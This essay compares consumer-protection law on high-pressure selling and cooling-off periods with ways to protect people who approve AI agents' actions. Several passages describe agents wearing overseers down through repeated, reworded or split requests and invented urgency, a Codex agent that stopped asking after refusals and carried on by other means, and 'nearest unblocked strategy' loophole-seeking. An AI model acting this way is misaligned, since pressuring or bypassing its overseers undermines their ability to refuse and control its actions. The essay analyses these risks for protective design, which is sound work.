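# High-pressure tactics, repeated requests and cooling-off rules as protection for people who oversee AI

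## How people are worn down, and why a ban is hard to write

High-pressure tactics get a person to agree by making refusal tiring, unpleasant or hurried, without offering better reasons to agree. Lawmakers have tried to curb them since the 1960s, mostly in door-to-door selling and mostly through cooling-off rules, which give buyers a few days to reconsider. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on someone's behalf, now stop along the way to ask for permission, and the people who answer can also get tired, rushed or careless. Lawmakers' long experience with sellers is an obvious place to look for ways to protect them.

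In 1971 the US Federal Trade Commission held hearings on a cooling-off rule for sales made in the home. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) reprints a statement by Christian White of the Public Interest Research Group. Some years earlier, a magazine seller had knocked at White's door in Philadelphia and said that each subscription earned points towards a college scholarship. White was too polite to slam the door and listened to the whole pitch in the living room. White said no twice, and both times the seller started again from the beginning. White signed rather than hear it again, since consenting was "the only way to get him out of the house".

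The case involved deception as well as pressure. The seller had falsely promised that White could cancel at any time, but attempts to cancel met with threats to White's credit rating, and the office address turned out to be fake. The false promise must have made signing easier, because White could expect to end the visit by signing and then cancel later. Still, White had refused the offer twice and signed mainly to end the visit, so an equally persistent but honest seller might have got the same signature.

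### Three routes to an unwanted yes

White's signature came mostly from attrition, which means getting a yes by making continued refusal tiring or unpleasant, without giving new reasons. The repeats added nothing to the first pitch, but by then saying no meant having to hear the whole pitch again.

Other people at the hearings described the same mechanism. Dianne McKaig of the Michigan Consumer Council said that such sellers exploit good manners and will "stay, and stay, and stay" until the customer's resistance gives out. Richard Levin, a law student, pointed out that a shopper can walk out of a store, while a householder who leaves by the back door still has a seller in the living room. M. Paul Smith, who headed a consumer council in Washington, spoke of people who felt so guilty about refusing that they bought things they knew they did not want or need and could not afford. These buyers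 judged the goods soundly but still complied, meaning that they did what another person asked without being convinced.

Urgency is pressure from a real or invented shortage of time to decide, and it can work on the first request. Richard Givens told the Commission that a seller at the door can plausibly say that the promised discount is lost if he has to come back, or that he cannot come back at all. Some sellers invented the shortage. Sovern quotes a 1970 decision in which a federal appeals court upheld findings against the encyclopedia publisher P.F. Collier & Son, whose agents had falsely told customers, among other things, that they were getting a special offer for a limited time.

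People can also be worn down by habituation, which means paying less attention to a kind of request because they have seen it many times. This can happen even if nobody asks for the same thing twice. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about the permission requests they get from AI agents. One recalled worrying about the requests at first, then noticing that they were all rather similar and ceasing to care. The effect can be large. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), paid testers stopped about 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Unlike White, who gave in to attrition because being asked again was so disagreeable, the practitioner had stopped minding the requests.

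Being worn down is different from being convinced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) borrows an example from the medical ethicists Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King. A doctor makes it clear that he or she will be annoyed if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient takes it to stay on good terms, despite not thinking it the best course. A patient who had been persuaded would have taken the drug because it seemed likely to help. Both patients say yes, so they look the same from outside. One rough way to tell them apart is to ask whether the person would give the same answer when rested, alone and in no hurry, with the same facts. White read the contract after the seller had gone and tried to cancel at once, but the contract also differed from what the seller had said, so White had new facts too.

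### Where a ban runs into trouble

A ban on these tactics works fairly well against lies, because one can check a statement against the facts, such as whether Collier's offer was for a limited time. A ban on wearing people down through honest persistence is harder to write, because there is no false statement to check.

It does contain a repeat request, which is a request made again, in the same or a similar form, after a refusal. But many repeat requests are good ones. Suppose an agent asks to delete a folder, and the person refuses because they believe it holds the only copy of some photographs. The agent replies that a backup exists and asks again. That is a fair correction, and an agent that kept quiet about the backup would be less useful. Cline's *Permission Handling*, the documentation of a programming agent, lists four possible responses to a refusal: ask the user for clarification,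 try a different tool for the same goal, try again with different parameters, or give up on that part of the task. Each is sensible on its own, but an agent that kept trying new tools and parameters, asking each time, would put its user in something like White's position.

A ban on pressure is appealing because it would stop unfair requests and allow fair ones, but a limit on the number of requests would not do this. Even if the first repeat is fair and the twentieth is harassment, it is hard to say where the change happens, because a fourth request may differ from the third only in coming later. Lawmakers often set arbitrary numbers, such as the three days allowed for cancelling a sale, and there may be good grounds for setting one here. But a limit of three requests would stop a fair fourth request as well as an unfair one.

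A drafter who banned manipulation and left the courts or engineers to define it would be handing them a question that philosophers have not settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts the main accounts into three groups, which define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, often because it is hidden, as trickery, or as pressure. Nagging fits badly with the first two. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone conceals nothing and need not say anything untrue, so a ban built on either account would let an honest version of White's seller carry on all afternoon. The pressure account does cover nagging, since nagging makes refusing harder, but it leaves open how much pressure is too much. Joel Feinberg, who held a pressure account, put compulsion at one end of a single scale and simple requests at the other, with manipulation and persuasion in between. On that scale, an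 ordinary request is a much weaker form of the same influence the ban would forbid.

Urgency is also hard to ban because many deadlines are real. An agent that warns its user that a disk will be full in ten minutes is creating urgency, but the user would rightly be annoyed not to get the warning. Other deadlines do not come from the agent. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that, with three hours to deliver a piece of work, they decided not to read anything the agent produced. Habituation may involve no wrongdoing, because a hundred proper requests on different matters can dull a person's attention, and a ban on pressure would not prohibit any of them.

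### The people who oversee AI

An AI overseer is a person who approves, refuses, corrects or stops what an AI system does. Often this is whoever is using the software. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five prominent commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI and found that four relied at least sometimes on the user to approve actions. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission policy, and the researchers found no way to turn this off or to approve actions in advance. Overseers also step in themselves. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary.

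Suppose Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, has changed a program and is about to run the program's automatic tests. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the user sees the command, npm test, with the description "Run the test suite", and is asked whether to proceed. The user can answer yes, yes with no further questions about that command, yes with a switch to automatic review, or no. A user who answers no can give the agent a reason, and the agent continues working. A request like this is ordinary and takes a moment to answer, but by Anthropic's own account developers face dozens or hundreds of such security decisions a day. Since August 2026, automatic review has been the default for new sessions on the company's individual and team plans.

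### The nearest unblocked strategy

Suppose a developer worries about overseers being worn down and gives an agent the rule "do not pressure your overseer". The agent can be expected to turn to the "nearest unblocked strategy", the option most like the forbidden one that the wording of the ban does not cover. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online reference work on making AI safe, illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose goal is human happiness. At first the AI tells jokes and helps people take out the garbage. As it grows more capable, it thinks of giving people heroin, so its programmers add a heavy penalty for that. It switches to cocaine. They penalise every drug on the schedule of prohibited substances, and it starts planning research into a new drug that is not on the schedule. Later patches lead it to build a separate machine to administer the heroin, then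 to pay humans to do it, then to plan an advertising campaign so that people will take heroin voluntarily.

In general, the AI has preferences *Uᵢ* on round *i*, and the best option it can find under them is *Xᵢ*, which its programmers dislike. The programmers add a penalty *Pᵢ* to exclude *Xᵢ*, which gives the AI new preferences *Uᵢ₊₁*. This seems to work until more options come within the AI's reach. The best of them is *Xᵢ₊₁*, which resembles *Xᵢ* but differs just enough to avoid *Pᵢ*.

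This happens only when there is some kind of search for whatever serves the goal, the setting is too rich for anyone to list every option close to the forbidden one, and there is no exact statement of what people value that could replace the patches. Banning the centre square works in tic-tac-toe because the board has only nine squares and none of the others plays almost like the centre. The pattern also occurs outside machines, and Arbital gives the example of businesses that respond to a new law by moving to the closest profitable practice that obeys its letter.

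A commenter on the entry objected that reasonable designers would not build an AI that maximises a goal minus a list of ad hoc penalties, because the approach looks doomed. The objection is largely fair. Present-day agents run on language models, which take instructions in ordinary words, and nobody gives them a formula for happiness with an exception for heroin. But the argument still applies to any agent that looks for another way when one is closed, and agents do this on purpose. One practitioner in the study by Salerno and colleagues had refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, while fixing a fault. Codex eventually stopped asking and carried on by some other means, and the practitioner could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. The researchers note that finding another way is often what the user wants, for instance when an agent finishes the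 job without touching sensitive data.

An agent that searches for ways to finish a task will, in effect, also search for ways to get approval, because approval is a step towards finishing. If the rule about overseers forbids repeating a refused request, the agent's nearest option is to reword it. If rewording is forbidden too, the agent can divide the action into five smaller ones, each of them new. If the rule also covers those, the agent can still truthfully mention a deadline, ask a colleague who has not yet refused, or place the request in the middle of a long run of harmless ones. Finally, it can do what Codex did and not ask. None of this requires malice. The rule is even harder to draft because almost all of these tactics have legitimate uses. Smaller requests are easier to review, and a conscientious employee takes a question to a second person when the first seems to have misunderstood.

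A defender of the ban could answer that a language model can apply the word "pressure" about as well as its users can, so the ban needs no list. This is a fair reply to part of Arbital's argument, which compares such words to "poisonous", a short word for a boundary that is hopelessly complicated to spell out in chemistry. Training on human writing gives a model much of that boundary. But it doesn't settle cases on which people disagree, such as a third polite request with a slightly better explanation, and a search for the nearest permitted option will tend to lead to those cases.

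There are three possible remedies. The first is to forbid the seller, or the agent, from using the tactics, and it is the only one that depends on recognising pressure. The second is to delay the decision so that haste and fatigue have time to pass. People might have to wait before they can say yes, their yes might lapse unless they repeat it later, or they might be able to withdraw it for some days afterwards. The third is to limit how soon or how often anyone may ask again after a refusal, however good the reason for asking.

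## The case for forbidding pressure

A ban on pressure puts the duty on the party who applies it. The magazine seller in White's living room chose to start the pitch again, and his company chose how to train and pay him. White was a polite host who wanted a stranger out of the house. Cooling-off rules usually help people like White only if they act afterwards, such as by reading a notice, remembering a date or posting a letter, and some will be too busy or embarrassed. Someone protected by a ban does not have to do anything, or even know that the ban exists.

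An authority can also enforce a ban without waiting for a victim to act. People who sign a contract just to end a salesperson's visit may never complain, because each has lost a fairly small sum and feels partly to blame. An official who reads a company's sales script can stop the practice for every customer, including those the sellers have not yet visited.

In some ways the argument is stronger for AI agents than for sellers. An agent's requests usually leave a record, while a seller's pitch in a living room may not. Before release, a developer can test an agent on thousands of simulated refusals and count how often it responds with pressure. Correcting the model then corrects every copy, which isn't possible with a sales force. Protections that rely on the overseer also add to the overseer's work, since an "are you sure?" screen is one more request for a tired person to answer.

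### How European law drafts the ban

The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) forbids businesses to treat consumers unfairly, using both a blacklist and general tests. The original blacklist had 31 entries, eight of them classed as aggressive practices. A listed practice is unfair in all circumstances, so an authority only has to show that it happened. Any other practice has to be assessed case by case.

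The list forbids traders from creating the impression that consumers cannot leave the premises until they have a contract. A trader who visits a home may not ignore the consumer's request to leave or not to return. Traders also may not make "persistent and unwanted solicitations" by telephone, fax, email or other remote media. The last two rules have an exception for enforcing a contractual obligation, as far as national law justifies it. Traders also may not explicitly tell a consumer that their own job or livelihood will be in jeopardy if the consumer does not buy.

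The list of misleading practices includes an entry on urgency. It forbids traders from falsely claiming that a product, or particular terms, will be available only for a very limited time, in order to get an immediate decision and deprive consumers of the chance to make an informed one.

Under Article 8, conduct that is not on the list is aggressive if the trader uses harassment, coercion or undue influence, and this significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice or conduct and leads the consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. It is enough that these effects are likely. The directive defines undue influence as exploiting a position of power to apply pressure, even without using or threatening force, in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. It does not define harassment. Article 9 lists factors for courts to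 weigh, including the timing, location, nature and persistence of the conduct, any threatening or abusive language, and whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement.

Under these rules, the false promise about cancellation in White's case would be easy to deal with, because it was a lie about the consumer's rights. The persistence would be harder, because the entry on home visits applies when a trader ignores a request to leave, and White had only refused a subscription. To be protected by that entry, a tired person still has to tell the trader to leave, which can feel rude.

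Article 8 looks more promising, because a court could consider that the pitch took place in the living room and started again after each refusal. But the court would have to decide whether this amounted to harassment or undue influence, and whether it would have overcome the average consumer, whom the directive describes as reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. The seller's lawyer would presumably argue that such a person would have told the seller to leave. The directive's preamble says that the test is not statistical and that national courts must use their own judgement, so a survey of how many people give in would not settle the matter.

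The European Union directive provides most of the enforcement powers a supporter of prohibition would want. Courts or authorities can order a trader to stop without proof that anyone lost money, or that the trader was negligent or meant any harm. They can also prohibit an imminent practice before it begins. Competitors can bring proceedings too, which helps when the victims are scattered and each has little at stake. Traders may also have to produce evidence for their factual claims, so a seller who announces that an offer ends tonight can be required to show that it does.

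However, the original directive did not change contract law. An authority could stop the seller, but the directive itself did not release a customer who had already signed. Since May 2022, an amendment has required member states to give consumers remedies such as compensation or, where relevant, a lower price or an end to the contract, but victims have to claim them.

### What a court had to decide

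*Commercial Practices, Aggressive*, an entry in the Max-EuP 2012 encyclopedia of European private law, describes the limits of "aggressive" as indefinite. Article 8 is general, some blacklist entries have little practical relevance, and only decisions by the EU's Court of Justice could make the concept more concrete.

One such decision, in June 2019, concerned Orange Polska, a Polish telephone company. Customers could order a contract online or by telephone, and the company then sent a courier with the papers. Customers had to decide whether to sign while the courier was there. Poland's consumer authority considered this an aggressive practice. The dispute reached the country's Supreme Court, which asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the directive.

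The Court of Justice replied that this way of making contracts was not aggressive in all circumstances. Having to sign in front of a courier was not in itself undue influence, provided that the customer had been able to read the terms beforehand. But the Court said that the courier could make it aggressive, for example by telling customers that they would get worse terms if they put off signing, or that the courier could get a bad evaluation from their employer if the customer refused.

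Both examples resemble blacklisted practices but probably fall outside the list. The entry on time limits covers only false statements, and a warning about worse terms may be true. A company can even make it true by withdrawing the offer at midnight. The entry on livelihoods refers to a job in jeopardy, and a bad evaluation is less serious than that. A seller looking for the nearest unblocked strategy would find these two quickly, but the general test can still cover them.

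The drawback is that nobody knows for certain whether a tactic is forbidden until a court has ruled. The company, the authority and the Polish courts all had the same text, but it took a reference to the Court of Justice to settle what it meant for a courier on a doorstep. Even then, the answer depended on what each courier had said and done. The blacklist does not entirely avoid this problem, since someone has to decide when a solicitation has become "persistent".

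A company that expects to be in business for decades has reason to care about a ruling that comes years later, but the ruling is less useful to an overseer whose agent has just asked for the fourth time to delete a folder. The directive would rarely cover that overseer anyway, because it protects people who are acting outside their trade or profession and making decisions about buying, paying for or keeping a product. A programmer who approves commands at work is doing neither.

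### Rules for AI systems

The nearest legal equivalent is Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. Its wording closely follows the 2005 directive in requiring that the technique appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Article 5 protects anyone, at work or at home, but unlike the directive, it applies only if the decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

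As adopted in 2024, Article 5 has no specific rule on urgency or on asking again after a refusal. An invented deadline could count as a deceptive technique if enough harm followed. Asking honestly for a fifth time is neither subliminal nor deceptive, and philosophers have not settled whether it is "purposefully manipulative". A separate prohibition covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It does not cover an overseer's fatigue at the end of a ten-hour shift.

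Developers' own rules are more specific in places. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which describes the character and conduct the company wants from its Claude models, rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's rational agency. It also gives users some protections that businesses building products on Claude cannot switch off. One is that Claude should not manipulate users against their interests, for example through "false urgency", threats or exploiting their emotions.

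This is close to the European blacklist and has a similar gap, because the urgency has to be false and the listed examples do not include repeating an honest request. The phrase "against their interests" is also a problem for agents. An agent that keeps asking to run a command is usually trying to finish a job its user wants done, so it could classify its persistence as a service. The broader rule about psychological weaknesses might still cover attrition, if being too tired to go on refusing counts as a weakness. The constitution is clearer about what a stuck agent should do. It treats reporting that a task cannot be done as specified as much better than getting round a safeguard, and that standard would count against what Codex did when it stopped asking and carried on.

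OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec* (2025), settles conflicts between instructions through a "chain of command". The October 2025 version forbids a model from trying to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, and gives psychological manipulation as an example of steering. This would forbid an agent from wearing its user down to gain access it wanted for its own purposes. The rule applies less clearly to the ordinary case, in which an agent presses for approval to fix a fault, because that agent is pursuing the user's agenda. The chain of command may be more useful here, because a user's refusal is an instruction, and an agent that treats it as an invitation to negotiate is arguably not following it.

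Microsoft AI released a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026) for public consultation in September. Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the 37-page code is meant to guide the development of models in 2027 and beyond. According to GeekWire's *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (2026), it bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) that models must also fail a task rather than work around the rules.

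Those provisions would support a ban on pressure, though they address other things. An agent that must accept failure has less reason to press for approval. If an agent must not hide its reasoning, a reviewer has a better chance of telling whether the agent mentioned a deadline because the deadline mattered or because the user had just refused.

All of these company documents take effect differently from the directive. A trader can read the law and worry about a penalty, but a developer has to train a model to behave as the document describes, and the training may not fully succeed. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude might not always live up to the constitution, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. A ban in one of these documents is therefore better evidence of what a company is aiming for than of what an overseer will experience, so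 someone still has to measure how often the agents break it.

### Learning the rule behind the rules

Developers face much the same choice between specific rules and a general standard as the drafters of the directive. In presenting its constitution, Anthropic grants that specific rules make a model more predictable, transparent and testable, and it keeps a few for especially high-stakes behaviour. But models can apply such rules badly in situations that nobody anticipated, so for most purposes the company prefers broad principles and judgement. A blacklist for agents would therefore be easier to check than a general standard, but also easier to get round. An agent would also have to apply a general standard itself, because no judge is on hand to do it.

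The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has suggested a way to get some of the benefits of both. He imagines a cleaning robot that rushes through its work and breaks a white vase. Its owners add a patch, "don't break any white vases", and the robot breaks a blue one. They forbid that too, and it breaks a red one. Armstrong proposes that the robot should treat the patches as examples and work out what they have in common, presumably that it should not break vases. A child whose grandfather shouts about a broken white vase easily understands that the blue ones should not be broken either.

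Armstrong points out that even one patch takes some learning, because the robot has to recognise a white vase in any place and any light. The larger hope is that a system given enough patches of different kinds could infer restrictions that are not in any of them.

The alternative is to patch one loophole at a time, which has a poor record against a capable search. In the early 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat used a program called Eurisko to design fleets for a naval wargame. It found that moderately damaged warships could swap places with ships held in reserve, and the organisers changed the rules for 1982 to make this slower. According to Lenat, the changes created more loopholes than they closed. One new design was a ship that sank itself when damaged so that it wouldn't reduce the fleet's agility.

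To apply this idea to pressure, developers might forbid an agent to repeat a refused request in the same words, reword it, split it into smaller requests, or invent a deadline. A system that learned the purpose of these patches might arrive at a rule like "do not get approval by making it burdensome to refuse". It would then also avoid asking one colleague after another until someone agreed, although no patch mentions colleagues.

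But the same patches fit other rules equally well. An agent could learn to avoid only the four listed tactics and treat any others as allowed. It could learn never to return to a person who has refused, and so fail to mention the backup that made deleting the folder safe. Or it could learn that requests lead to penalties, and stop asking. To rule out these interpretations, the developers would need examples of good conduct that look similar to the bad, such as a second request that corrects a real misunderstanding, or a warning about a disk that really is filling up. They could then test the result by leaving one tactic out of the training and checking whether the agent avoids it anyway.

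They would also need reliable judgements about which examples are acceptable. These are harder to get for pressure than for vases, because it is clear whether a vase is broken. An overseer's approval does not show that a request was acceptable, since a request that wears someone down also ends in approval. If approval were the test, the agent would learn to wear people down. Armstrong raised a more general worry that a system learning from people might learn to manipulate them. The judges should therefore be people who did not receive the requests and are not tired of them. They would have to see whole sessions, because the fifth request in a series can look reasonable on its own.

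Even good judges will disagree about borderline cases. More examples would not help much there, because the judges share no rule for the system to learn. The developers would have to decide how much persistence to allow, and then tell the judges.

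## The case for a cooling-off period

A cooling-off rule avoids the question of how much persistence is too much. The buyer gets some days to think and can back out in that time, whether the seller nagged, invented a deadline or behaved well. Eidenmüller, in *Why Withdrawal Rights?* (2011), points out that consumers can use such a right for any reason or none. A court therefore doesn't have to establish what a courier said on the doorstep. A seller who finds a tactic that no blacklist mentions is no better off, because the buyer can still cancel.

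### Why pressure should stop paying

Senator Frank Moss made this argument in 1971, at the Federal Trade Commission hearings where Christian White described the magazine seller. In testimony that Sovern quotes, Moss said that if a purchase had to make as much sense after "mature reflection" as during the pitch, "there will be no purpose served by a high-pressure tactic" designed to get a signature before the customer could think.

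A seller who visits 100 homes in a month might sell to ten of them with a relaxed pitch, and to ten more by refusing to leave until people buy just to end the visit. Without a right to cancel, pressure has doubled the seller's sales. If all ten reluctant buyers cancel the next morning, the pressure has earned the seller nothing. But if only one cancels, the seller keeps nine extra sales and has a reason to continue. Moss's argument therefore assumes that the effect of the pitch wears off within the cooling-off period and that most people who regret signing will act on that regret, but in practice few buyers cancel.

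Even if a legal right to cancel does not deter sellers, it can help their customers afterwards. With that right, White could have signed, waited for the seller to leave and then cancelled by letter, without being rude.

The right to cancel can also make customers more willing to sign. Jerome Shuman, a law professor, told the Commission that sellers could use it as a sales point by telling customers they were safer buying at the door than in a shop. In 2010, Sovern surveyed firms that have to offer cancellation and asked whether it made buyers more willing to buy. Of those that answered, 31% said yes and 58% said no. The rule helps the seller when a hesitant customer signs because they can cancel, and then never does.

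The British committee that first recommended a cooling-off period did so despite doubts. The government set up the Molony Committee in 1959 to review consumer protection, including hire purchase, in which a customer pays for goods in instalments and does not own them until the end. In its 1962 report, the committee recommended a 72-hour cooling-off period to give people a full opportunity to understand the bargain and weigh it against their needs and resources. But it called the idea that responsible adults should not be free to make a binding bargain on the spot "novel and not inherently attractive", and it was no keener on letting one party cancel a bargain already made. It also worried that a salesman willing to deceive a customer would be just as willing to deceive the finance company about the order of events.

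American sellers objected more strongly. David Yoho, who spoke for a group of home-improvement firms, asked what would become of a country that told a man to give his word and then let him change it. *Doorstep Selling* (Heiderhoff, 2012) gives the usual reply that only a contract made with true freedom should be finally binding. On this view, cancelling a contract signed out of surprise or to get rid of a salesman is consistent with the principle that people must keep their agreements.

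That only partly answers Yoho, because the right also covers customers who chose freely and then found a better price. In those cases, the seller loses a fair bargain. The best defence is probably practical, since separating the pressured customers from the rest would bring back all the difficulties of a ban.

### From four days to fourteen

In 1961, a British MP asked the government to make hire-purchase contracts revocable within four days (Hansard, 1961). The government brought in a bill after the Molony Committee reported, and the minister, Lord Drumalbyn, explained it to the House of Lords (Hansard, *Hire-Purchase (No. 2) Bill*). Many complaints were about salesmen who called during the day, found a housewife alone and got her signature before she could talk to her husband. Others were about couples who had given in together.

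The bill gave customers the three days the committee had proposed, plus the rest of the day on which their copy of the agreement arrived. The copy had to come by post, to reduce the risk of trickery. The committee had wanted to make breaking the rules a criminal offence, but the government thought it enough that a seller who broke them could not enforce the agreement.

Lord Lucas of Chilworth asked why someone who bought a £2,000 car in a showroom could not cancel, while someone who signed at home could. Drumalbyn agreed that shops had glib salesmen too, but argued that a rule for shops would interfere with an enormous number of transactions and cause many delays. He considered doorstep pressure a distinct and particularly serious evil. Every later law that relies on the place of sale makes the same compromise, excluding some people who were pressured in a shop and protecting some who were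 comfortable buying at home.

The Hire-Purchase Act 1964 came into force on 1 January 1965. For credit sales, in which the customer owned the goods from the start and paid in instalments, the cooling-off right applied only if the price was above £30. Three and a half months later, an MP complained that most things sold at the door cost less than £30, and that talk of a cooling-off period had given many buyers a false sense of security (Hansard, 1965).

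Cooling-off laws spread quickly. Michigan passed one in 1965, and in 1971 a witness told the Federal Trade Commission that 21 states and three cities had them. Connecticut gave buyers one day to cancel, and Pennsylvania gave them two. NSW Parliament's *Door-to-Door Sales* (1967) gave buyers in the Australian state of New South Wales five days to end a credit purchase. The Commission issued its own rule in 1972, giving buyers three business days to cancel a purchase of $25 or more.

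Sovern concludes that American lawmakers chose a three-day period more by intuition than by rigorous analysis. Representative Fred Rooney thought it long enough for a husband and wife to talk the purchase over, while other witnesses wanted five days or a week. One commentator, Byron Sher, expected buyers to recover soon after the salesman left. Sher also saw a drawback to a longer period, because many sellers would hold back the goods until it ended.

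The American cooling-off period is still three business days. The Federal Trade Commission reviewed the rule in 1995 and voted 5–0 to keep it. In its next review, the Commission considered whether to raise the $25 purchase threshold for inflation, since $25 in 1972 was worth about $130 forty years later. Most commenters opposed a higher threshold. The Commission's *Trade Regulation Rule Concerning Cooling-Off Period for Sales Made at Homes* (2015) kept it at $25 for sales in the buyer's home, where complaints about pressure were concentrated, and raised it to $130 elsewhere. Inflation has therefore gradually extended the rule to smaller purchases in the home. The Commission's *Regulatory Agenda*, published in August 2026, lists the rule among current rulemakings, most of which are routine ten-year reviews.

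European countries have moved towards longer cooling-off periods. According to Heiderhoff, Belgium, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden already regulated doorstep selling in the early 1970s. A European directive of 1985 required a cooling-off period of at least seven days, though member states could exempt contracts of up to €60. Many states gave two weeks. The Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 set 14 days for both doorstep and distance sales, though states may exempt doorstep contracts of up to €50. Since May 2022, states have been able to extend this to 30 days for sales made during an unsolicited home visit or a sales excursion. Since June 2026, firms that sell online have had to let customers withdraw from the contract on the website or app itself.

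The Australian Consumer Law, which took effect in 2011, gives buyers ten business days to cancel unsolicited sales above A$100. Sellers generally can't take payment during that period.

### Three ways to build in a delay

Nearly all these laws give the buyer a right to cancel, and the agreement stands unless the buyer withdraws in time. Part I of the 1964 Act, *Amendment of Law relating to Hire-Purchase and Credit-Sale in England and Wales*, gave this right to customers who signed somewhere other than trade premises. The seller had to post the customer a copy that explained the right and gave an address for cancelling. The customer could cancel from signing until the end of the fourth day, counting the day the copy arrived as the first, by sending a notice in any words that showed an intention to withdraw. The notice took effect when posted, so a seller could not defeat it by leaving the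 letter unopened.

The law then treated the agreement as if it had never taken effect. Customers could recover what they had paid and keep the goods until they were repaid. They did not have to return the goods themselves, because the seller had to ask for them in writing and collect them. This made cancelling about as easy as a law could make it in 1964, but the sale still stood unless the customer acted.

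A confirmation requirement reverses the usual cooling-off rule, so that the agreement lapses unless the buyer says yes again after a delay. The National Consumer Law Center's draft National Consumer Act of 1970, a model for legislators, came close to this. Consumers who agreed to buy something away from the seller's place of business would owe nothing unless they sent the seller a written affirmation. The drafters reasoned that a person under pressure at home "has not exercised full volition". For other purchases above $50 they proposed an ordinary three-day cancellation right, keeping the stricter rule for places where they expected more pressure.

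Donald Elberson, who ran a New York consumer group, urged the Commission to adopt the same approach. He thought three days was too short for a buyer to gather information, and wanted a sale to remain incomplete until the buyer sent approval. This protects buyers who do nothing because they are busy, embarrassed or unaware of the law. A buyer who wants the goods has to send approval, and the seller has every reason to remind them. The approval has to come after a delay, because otherwise a persistent seller could get both the purchase and the approval in one visit.

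A waiting period is a fixed time that must pass before a decision can be made or take effect. In 1968 Representative Cahill proposed one for loans secured on a borrower's home. The lender would have had to disclose the loan's details at least three days before the transaction, so even a willing borrower could not have committed on the day of the sales pitch. If nobody acted after the three days, there would be no loan.

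The House of Representatives adopted the proposal without debate. House and Senate negotiators then changed it to a right to cancel until midnight on the third business day after the transaction, or after the lender provided the required information if that came later. Their report gave no reason for the change. The number of days stayed the same, but a borrower who did nothing would now have the loan instead of not getting it. The negotiators also exempted first mortgages used to buy the home.

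The 1968 change may have avoided some trouble, judging by what happened when Congress later imposed a wait. A 1974 law, RESPA, prevented house buyers from completing their purchase until at least twelve days after they had received certain information. Some waited much longer, and lenders may have worsened the delays to discredit the law. Sovern describes angry buyers mobbing Senator William Proxmire at a Green Bay Packers football game and chanting "down with RESPA". Later rules required the final information only one business day before completion. Most of the buyers held up by the 1974 law had presumably made up their minds long before, but a compulsory wait delays them just as it delays someone who has just met a pushy salesman.

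The designs overlap in practice. When sellers hold back goods until the cancellation period ends, a cancellation right also works as a waiting period, though a buyer who does nothing still gets the goods. The delay also does not stop a seller from phoning every day until it ends. A confirmation requirement gives the seller a particular reason to call, because the sale depends on the buyer agreeing a second time.

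### When a right to withdraw is worth its cost

In 2000, Pamaria Rekaiti and Roger Van den Bergh, whom Sovern quotes, gave three economic grounds for cooling-off periods: irrational behaviour, situational monopoly and asymmetric information. The seller in the living room has a situational monopoly because no competitor is there to offer a better price. Information is asymmetric because the seller knows the quality of the encyclopedia and the customer doesn't. Rekaiti and Van den Bergh argue that a cooling-off period works for irrational buyers if their perception of risk returns to normal before the period ends and they are no longer exposed to the sales technique.

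Rekaiti and Van den Bergh also expect the right to cancel to improve what sellers offer, but only if enough people use it. Only alert buyers will find something better and cancel. If they are a small minority, a firm may earn more by refunding them and selling poor goods to everyone else. Delay and uncertainty also raise the cost of trade, so both writers accept that a cooling-off period can do more harm than good.

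Eidenmüller argues that lawmakers should grant a withdrawal right only if its benefits clearly exceed its costs. The benefit is that it stops buyers from going through with contracts that are worth less to them than the price. The costs include handling withdrawals, uncertainty while the period runs, and delay. In a competitive market, all customers pay these costs through prices, including those who never withdraw.

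The test is *m × u × L > c*, where *m* is the share of contracts that are mistakes, *u* is the share of mistaken buyers who withdraw, *L* is the average loss that each of them avoids, and *c* is the cost of the right per contract. If one contract in fifty is a mistake that costs the buyer £200, and every mistaken buyer withdraws, the right saves £4 per contract. If only one mistaken buyer in ten withdraws, it saves 40p. Eidenmüller adds that people learn from bad bargains, which is a reason to let some of them stand. The case for a right is therefore strongest when a mistake has serious consequences.

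On this basis Eidenmüller accepts withdrawal rights in three situations, with different rules for each. One is distance selling, where buyers cannot inspect a coat before it arrives. They lack information but are under no particular pressure, so they can decide for themselves whether a right to return it is worth a slightly higher price. Eidenmüller would require sellers to offer them that choice, much as an airline might offer insurance with a ticket.

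Doorstep selling is different, because surprise, time pressure or the difficulty of ending the conversation distorts what the buyer seems to want. The right to cancel has to be compulsory here, because a buyer who would sign anything to get the seller out of the house would also sign away that right. The Federal Trade Commission reasoned similarly in 2015, when a sellers' association asked to replace the official notice with companies' own return policies. The Commission said that without a federal minimum, buyers might have to negotiate their right to cancel in the middle of a high-pressure sale.

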